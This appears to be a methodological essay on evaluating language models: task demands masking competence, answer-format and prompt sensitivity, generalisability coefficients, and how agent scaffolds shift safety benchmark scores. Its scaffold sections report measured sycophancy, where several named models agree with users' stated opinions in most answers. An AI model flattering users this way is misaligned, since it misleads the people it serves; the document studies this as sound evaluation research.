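Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that an auxiliary demand often lowers some models' scores more than others, which can change the models' ranking. They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and gave each test in an easier and a harder form. On two kinds of reasoning problem, the model chose between given answers in the easier form and produced its own in the harder one. On word prediction and grammar, they read off the model's probabilities in the easier form and asked it a question in the harder one.

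They called the difference between the two forms the demand gap. If *a*<sub>L</sub> is the accuracy with low demands and *a*<sub>H</sub> the accuracy with high demands, the gap is

ln[*a*<sub>L</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>L</sub>)] − ln[*a*<sub>H</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>H</sub>)]

A small model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has a gap of about 0.98, while a large one that falls from 90 to 85 percent has a gap of about 0.46. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger in all four areas, although the trend was not statistically reliable for one kind of reasoning. In the Pythia family of models, the gap stayed fairly flat on most of the tests. In one model tested throughout its training, an ability appeared earlier on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

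Some of the gap on the reasoning problems may come from guessing. One problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The easier test checks only whether the model prefers the right answer, $1.50, to the tempting $3. A model that can't solve the problem and guesses will pass this test half the time but will almost never produce $1.50 when it has to generate the answer, so it will show a large demand gap even though it has no hidden ability.

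Word prediction gives much better evidence. These models learned to predict the next word, so they can certainly do it. When the researchers added the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", the models generally gave the right word a lower probability, and the drop was larger for smaller models. Guessing can't explain the drop, because the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting correct choices.

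The models are now old and were all base models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But the study is a good reason not to infer that an ability first appears at a certain model size when the test also requires something else that is hard for smaller models.

### Does training on several formats close the gap?

If the answer format is the obstacle, training on different formats should help. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. A question counted as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. They trained the open-weight model GLM4-9B on some questions and tested it on others. The table shows the percentage of test questions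 it solved.

| Training | In at least one format | In all four formats | As multiple choice | As an open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 26.6 |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 34.2 |
| A random 30 percent in four formats, the rest as multiple choice | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| The same number of examples, all multiple choice | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 26.6 |

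Extra multiple-choice training improved the model's multiple-choice performance but not its ability to solve a question in all four formats, so variety of format mattered more than the amount of training.

The gap shrank in relative terms but stayed large. Of the questions the model could solve in at least one format, it solved 16 percent in every format before training and 21 percent afterwards. In percentage points, the gap between the first two columns grew from about 65 to 73.

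Those figures probably make the model look less consistent than it is, because the true-or-false questions are easy to guess. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three wordings will get at least two right half the time. So the model may not have known the answers to many of the questions it "solved in at least one format." It would be fairer to correct for guessing before measuring whether knowledge carries over between formats.

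Model size made more difference than the extra training. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26 percent of the questions in all four formats without the training and 31 percent with it. The smaller model made modest gains on a separate benchmark, where its score on open questions rose from 23.4 to 24.6 percent. Part of the original failure was probably due to format, but the training results don't establish that the rest was.

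### A procedure for testing an explanation

A dispute about analogy puzzles helps show what a tester should do. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lewis and Mitchell in which language models did worse on such puzzles when the alphabet was reordered. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required the models to count places in the alphabet, which they did badly without software.

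A tester could examine that reply in five steps:

1. Name the auxiliary demand before looking for a better score. Here it is counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet. It has to be separate from the ability in question, and it is, since someone could be good at analogies and bad at counting.
2. Remove that demand and change nothing else. The tester could print a number next to each letter of the new alphabet. Giving the model Python would be a less clean test, because Python can help with more than counting.
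3. Add the demand to a task that the model can certainly do. If it can name the letter two places after M in the ordinary alphabet, the tester can ask the same question about the new alphabet.
4. Check for shortcuts. If the last letter moves two places in every puzzle, a model can succeed without looking at the example, so the change should vary.
5. Try new items, such as other alphabets and other kinds of change, without further help or feedback.

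The table shows what each result would support.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The score rises when the demand is gone | The demand was an obstacle, or its removal gave away part of the answer |
| The score stays low | This demand doesn't explain the failure, though another might |
| The demand also lowers the score on the easy task | It is a real obstacle for this model |
| The easy task remains easy | The explanation loses much of its force |
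| The score falls when the shortcut no longer works | Some of the earlier success was a false positive |
| The score holds up without the shortcut | The model probably used the intended ability, unless there is another shortcut |
| The model succeeds on new items | It has a fairly general ability |
| The model fails on new items | The ability is narrow, or the earlier items taught it something specific |

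Deciding between competence and performance takes more than one result. There is a strong case that the model has the competence but a task demand hides it if removing the demand raises the score, adding it to an easy task lowers the score, and the improvement holds on new items that can't be solved by shortcuts. There is a strong case that the model lacks the competence if it keeps failing after the tester has removed each plausible demand, and those demands don't lower its scores on easier tasks.

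Hu and Frank's word-prediction test is a clear example of step 3. The paired grammar test is a weaker example of step 2, because it removed the question but also replaced judging one sentence with comparing two. Changing ConceptARC from pictures to text has a similar weakness, because it removes the need to read a picture but introduces digits, which offer shortcuts of their own.

Step 3 also has a weakness, because a demand that is harmless on an easy task may still cause trouble on a hard one, just as a person can talk while walking but not while doing long division. The easy task should therefore take up nearly as much of the model's capacity as the original. If no such task exists, finding no effect is only weak evidence that the demand is harmless on the original task.

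### Excuses that can't fail

Dentella and colleagues saw the main danger in this kind of argument. If defenders can dismiss every test a model fails as unsuitable, no result can disprove the claim that the model has human-like language. They were right to worry, because someone who explains every failure by saying that the model has the knowledge but the test hid it is no longer making a claim about the model.

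The paired grammar test avoids this because a model could have failed it. If davinci3 had preferred the ungrammatical sentences or shown no preference, that would have counted against its competence. An explanation that attributes a failure to performance should also make a prediction that could turn out wrong. If a model did poorly on the analogies because they required counting, it should also do poorly on other tasks that require the same counting.

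Millière and Rathkopf call a demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is separate from the ability being tested. The definition is useful, but a lower score alone doesn't prove that an obstacle is unfair, because removing a shortcut also lowers scores while making a test fairer.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If they dismiss every success as memorisation or a new shortcut, their view also becomes impossible to disprove. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for refusing to see human-like abilities in animals. A claim that a model used a shortcut should also come with a test, such as a set of items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

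Both sides can protect themselves by writing down in advance which demands they will remove and which result would count against them. They also need to limit how many changes to the test they try, because each additional change is another chance for the score to rise by luck. The tester should then try the change that seemed to work on new items. If the model fails those too, the tester should stop crediting it with the ability until someone can name another obstacle and predict where else it would cause failures.

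## Treating context as a factor to be measured

Most studies of an ability use a single format, so they can't show whether their results depend on it. If the results do, a later study with a different format may reach the opposite conclusion without anyone knowing why. Differences in format probably explain why older studies disagreed about whether young children understand density. They probably also explain much of the disagreement between two recent studies about whether JSON lowers the same Claude model's score.

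Meindertsma, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Preschooler's Scientific Reasoning in Adult–Child Interactions*, complain that some researchers study children's scientific reasoning with a Piaget-style interview and others with a partly fixed list of questions, but they don't check how the choice affects the results.

The researchers asked 20 children, aged about five, to predict and explain what would happen in four tasks. The children predicted best in a task about floating and sinking (55 percent correct) and worst in one with two connected syringes (31 percent). But only eight of the 20 did best on floating and sinking. If all the tasks were equally hard, about five would do so by chance. Which child looks most advanced may therefore depend on the task. Each child did each task only once, so luck may explain some of this variation.

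They also compared four ways of running the interview, using these children and 15 others. The strictest script produced the most correct predictions and the highest peak level of explanation. They had expected it to bring out the least advanced reasoning, because it stops the adult from adapting to the child. Each adult used only one procedure, so differences between the adults may partly explain the results.

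AI researchers make the same complaint. *POSIX* (2024) points out that model cards, the documents that companies publish about their models, often contain no analysis of how much results depend on the prompt. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to statistical models for benchmarks, warns that common ways of analysing results can confuse different notions of performance.

The complaint is too broad if it covers all research on people. Survey researchers often give random halves of a sample different wordings of the same question. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, have long treated context as a variable, as in Garner's 1954 experiment on loudness. Even so, researchers can overlook a variable for a long time, and they may have done so with the predictability of feedback, which Ashby and Vucovich varied. AI researchers have also published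 many studies of prompt wording, but ordinary tests still rarely include this kind of variation.

### Crossing formats with test-takers

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every test-taker answers every item in every format. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, then divides the variation in the scores among its sources. If we leave out random noise, a model's score in a given format is

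score = overall average + model effect + format effect + interaction

The model effect is how much better or worse the model does across all formats. The format effect is how much easier or harder the format is for every model. The interaction is how much the format helps or hurts this model compared with the others.

Suppose model A scores 80 percent in multiple choice and model B scores 74. If both lose ten points on open questions, A still leads, by 70 to 64. But if A loses 14 points and B loses six, B leads by 68 to 66. The format effect cancels out when we subtract one model's score from the other's:

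score<sub>A</sub> − score<sub>B</sub> = (model effect<sub>A</sub> − model effect<sub>B</sub>) + (interaction<sub>A</sub> − interaction<sub>B</sub>)

Apart from noise, only an interaction between model and format can change which model ranks higher. A uniform format effect still matters if the score has to meet a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 75 percent, model A passes on multiple-choice questions but fails on open ones.

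The generalisability coefficient, *G*, estimates how far a ranking would hold up in other formats of the same kind. Let σ²<sub>M</sub> be the variance of the model effects, σ²<sub>MF</sub> the variance of the interaction, and *n* the number of formats over which we average. Then

*G* = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MF</sub>/*n*)

If the model variance is 40 and the model-by-format variance is 20, one format gives 40/(40 + 20), or 0.67. Five formats give 40/(40 + 4), or 0.91.

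Adding formats can raise the coefficient more than adding questions in the same format. A test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions has a coefficient of at most 0.67, while a test with 200 questions in each of five formats can reach about 0.91.

If the absolute score matters, the format effect also counts as error. With a format variance σ²<sub>F</sub>, the coefficient becomes

σ²<sub>M</sub> / [σ²<sub>M</sub> + (σ²<sub>F</sub> + σ²<sub>MF</sub>)/*n*]

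If the format variance is 30, this gives 0.44 with one format and 0.80 with five. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls the two versions relative and absolute reliability. A test can therefore rank models fairly well and still be poor at showing whether any of them meets a standard.

Repeating a test under the same conditions doesn't show how much the scores depend on those conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used language models to rate how appropriate second-language responses were. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generalisability coefficient for a single combination of prompt and model was only 0.74. The largest source of error was disagreement between models about which responses deserved higher ratings.

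A high coefficient shows that the formats give consistent results, but those results may not reflect the capability the test is meant to measure. For example, five formats that allow the same shortcut will consistently rank the models by how well they use it.

### Scaffolds and safety scores

Gringras used a crossed design to find out how much scaffolds affect safety scores. Six leading models from February 2026 answered questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and when to refuse a request. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

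- In ReAct, the model could work in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The models gave the safe or correct answer 75.9 percent of the time when they answered directly, about 75 percent with ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, and 68.6 percent with map-reduce.

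These averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama 4.

Part of the drop under map-reduce seems to be a format effect. The calls that answered the separate parts almost never received the answer options, although the call that combined the results did. When Gringras gave the options to every call on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so missing options can't explain the whole drop.

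The table shows how much of the variance in individual answers each source explained. The shares don't add up to 100 because one model has no usable sycophancy results.

| Source | Share of variance (percent) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 77.6 |

The scaffold's share is only 0.5 percent, even though it includes the drop of 7.3 points under map-reduce. All the shares are small because most of the variation is between individual answers given by the same model on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. The benchmark's share is large by comparison because some benchmarks are harder than others, which by itself doesn't change how the models rank. The interaction between model and benchmark matters more for the ranking, and it is larger than the model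 effect.

Gringras also estimated a generalisability coefficient of 0.25 (95 percent interval 0 to 0.88) for a single safety score averaged over all the scaffolds and benchmarks. With only five models, the data can't show whether such a score would be useless or very good. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

A low coefficient here may mean that "safety" covers several properties, not that the benchmarks are bad. For example, a model can be good at avoiding social bias and still agree too readily with its users. In that case, it would be better to report the benchmarks separately than to add more of them to an average.

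Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models being compared, also helped to build the software that ran these tests, which is a possible source of bias. Excluding this model reduces the drop under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

### When an average hides a reversal

Gringras's comparison of questions with and without answer options shows the difference between a uniform format effect and an interaction. Five of the models answered 220 questions in both formats. On MMLU, every model scored 7 to 11 points higher with options, so the format shifted all scores by a similar amount. On sycophancy, the gain from removing the options ranged from 3 to 33 points. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic.

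| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points with options, and Opus leads by 15 points without them.

These percentages imply a model variance of about 198, an interaction variance of 79 and a format variance of 177. The formulas above give a coefficient for ranking the models of about 0.71 with one format and 0.83 with two. For absolute scores, the coefficient is only 0.44 with one format and 0.61 with two. These figures are rough because some of the "interaction" is noise from having only 70 sycophancy questions, and because the two formats used different graders.

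Averaging raises the coefficient, but it makes the top two models look equally good. GPT-5.2 and Opus both average 58.6 percent, although each is clearly better in one format. Someone who wants a model for open-ended conversation would do better to look at the second column.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found similar cases when they varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points with two. Qwen's average lead of 6.4 points hid this reversal. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 comparisons reversed, and in 15 of those the average still showed a single winner.

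One proposed rule is that the tester should average over a feature if its versions are interchangeable and it isn't specified in the reported result. The order of the options and small changes in the instructions usually meet both conditions. If the feature is specified, as in "accuracy with two examples", the tester should report each version separately. The tester should decide whether to average before seeing the data and, when in doubt, keep the versions separate. Separating versions that turn out to agree only makes real differences a little harder to detect.

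This is a good rule, but a label such as "with two examples" can be too coarse. Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, and its drop on ARC disappeared when Li and Ni presented the two examples as earlier turns of a chat. The number of examples was the same, so the drop also depended on how they were presented.

### Is it the wording or the scoring?

In one study, replacing the letters in front of the answer options with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Flaw or Artifact?* and argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from faulty scoring.

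One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a harder counterpart of ARC-Easy, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model graded Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

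The two methods differ in how they elicit answers as well as how they mark them, because one uses probabilities and the other uses a written answer. Still, the result shows that a large "prompt effect" may disappear when the model can answer in its own words. A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, software that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Some sensitivity to the template remained even with the judge, as the rank correlation for the four open-weight models was only 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond. People also graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27 percent of the questions overall and on nearly half of those from GPQA-Diamond. These changes can largely cancel out in the total score.

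How much the prompt matters also varies between tasks. *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared three common kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Prompts contributed little variance compared with the other sources, even when the interaction between prompts and models was included.

### Accessibility profiles

Hua and colleagues mostly varied the instructions around a question, while in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the question itself. For example, "What is the capital of France?" can become "Which city is France's capital?" They define a question's accessibility as the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, and the model's accessibility profile as the spread of these values across a benchmark.

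Two models with the same average can have very different profiles. Suppose one model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly in every wording and never gets the rest right. Another answers 40 percent correctly in every wording, and gets the other 60 percent right in half of the wordings. Both average 70 percent. To tell them apart, Faghih and colleagues use two measures. If *A* is the accessibility of a question and *k* the number of wordings tried, then, averaged over the questions,

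Access@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Reliable@*k* = average of *A*<sup>*k*</sup>

Access@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* wordings works, and Reliable@*k* is the chance that all of them do. With five wordings, both measures are 70 percent for the first model. For the second, Access@5 is 98 percent and Reliable@5 is 42 percent. The second model is the better choice if someone can check each answer and try again, but the first is better if mistakes go unnoticed.

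Real models show this pattern too. Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks and found 118 pairs whose average accessibility differed by no more than two points. In 53 percent of these pairs, one model had the higher Access@5 and the other the higher Reliable@5. The differences were often small, but on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

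Models can also give different answers to the same wording, so the researchers compared rewording with repetition. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, results differed more often between two wordings than between two attempts at the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6 percent of repeated attempts and 17.2 percent of reworded ones. A tester who repeats one wording five times will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate its reliability.

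Profiles can also show the effects of changing a model. Turning on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 lowered accuracy on MMLU by only 3.0 points on average. But 25 percent of the questions became more accessible and 32 percent became less so, and the share answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

A language model wrote the alternative wordings, and other models checked that they meant the same thing. People agreed with these checks on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they examined, so changes in meaning probably explain little of the variation. The profiles show that models are sensitive to wording. They are less useful for predicting how often a particular group of users will have problems, because the alternative wordings are not a sample of what users type.

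### What to report and what it costs

Much of what a reader needs is already in the tester's records. The table lists a reasonable minimum to report and the extra work each part requires.

| What to report | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, answer format, scaffold and scoring method | Almost none |
| The share of unreadable answers, and the score with and without them | None, because it uses the same answers |
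| How many questions the model gets right in every wording, and in at least one | Little, if each question needs only two wordings |
| Scores with and without answer options | Up to twice as many answers, plus a way to grade free text |
| How much variance comes from the interaction between model and format | Several formats, each answered by every model |

The treatment of unreadable answers can noticeably change a measured effect. Under map-reduce, the software could not find an answer in 5.7 percent of Opus's responses to the multiple-choice benchmarks. Opus's safety score fell by 14.7 points if Gringras counted these responses as failures, and by 10.7 points if they were left out. A company that wants to use the scaffold cares about the first figure, while a researcher who studies the model's tendencies may care more about the second.

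The scoring method can matter even more. Gringras rescored refusals with a keyword-matching program and found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 when a judge model scored the answers.

Testing different wordings doesn't have to take more answers than an ordinary benchmark run. Faghih and colleagues kept the number the same by asking half of the questions in two wordings each. On every benchmark except the small MATH-500, this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as a normal run estimates accuracy. The same method can estimate how many questions a model gets right in both wordings, although that is a weaker requirement than getting them right in ten.

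Once testers have collected the answers, they need only statistical software to divide the variance. NIST has done this for 22 leading models on three benchmarks, using a method that also estimates each question's difficulty.

Testing every combination of features is not realistic. Five features with three versions each give 243 conditions, and every model would have to answer the questions in each one. A small pilot can show which features affect some models more than others, so that the full test only needs to vary those. Adding formats doesn't make up for having few models. The interval around Gringras's coefficient is wide mainly because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ.

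### When one format is enough

One format is enough if it matches how people will use the system, as when a model only has to sort emails into fixed categories. But the tester shouldn't present the result as a general measure of ability.

It may also be enough for a rough ranking. In the data from Faghih and colleagues, ranking models by ordinary accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by their average over many wordings, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99. It is less helpful for models with similar accuracy. In 40 of the 164 pairs within three points of each other, the more accurate model got every wording right for a smaller share of questions than the other model did.

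Those rankings compared different wordings of a question, and a change of format can have a larger effect. GPT-5.2 led by 15 points on sycophancy with answer options but trailed by 15 without them, so a large lead in one format doesn't guarantee a lead in another. A tester who wants to rank models by multiple choice alone should first test them on a sample of the questions in both formats. If every model gains or loses about the same amount, as on MMLU, multiple choice will probably give the right order, but the scores will still depend on the format.
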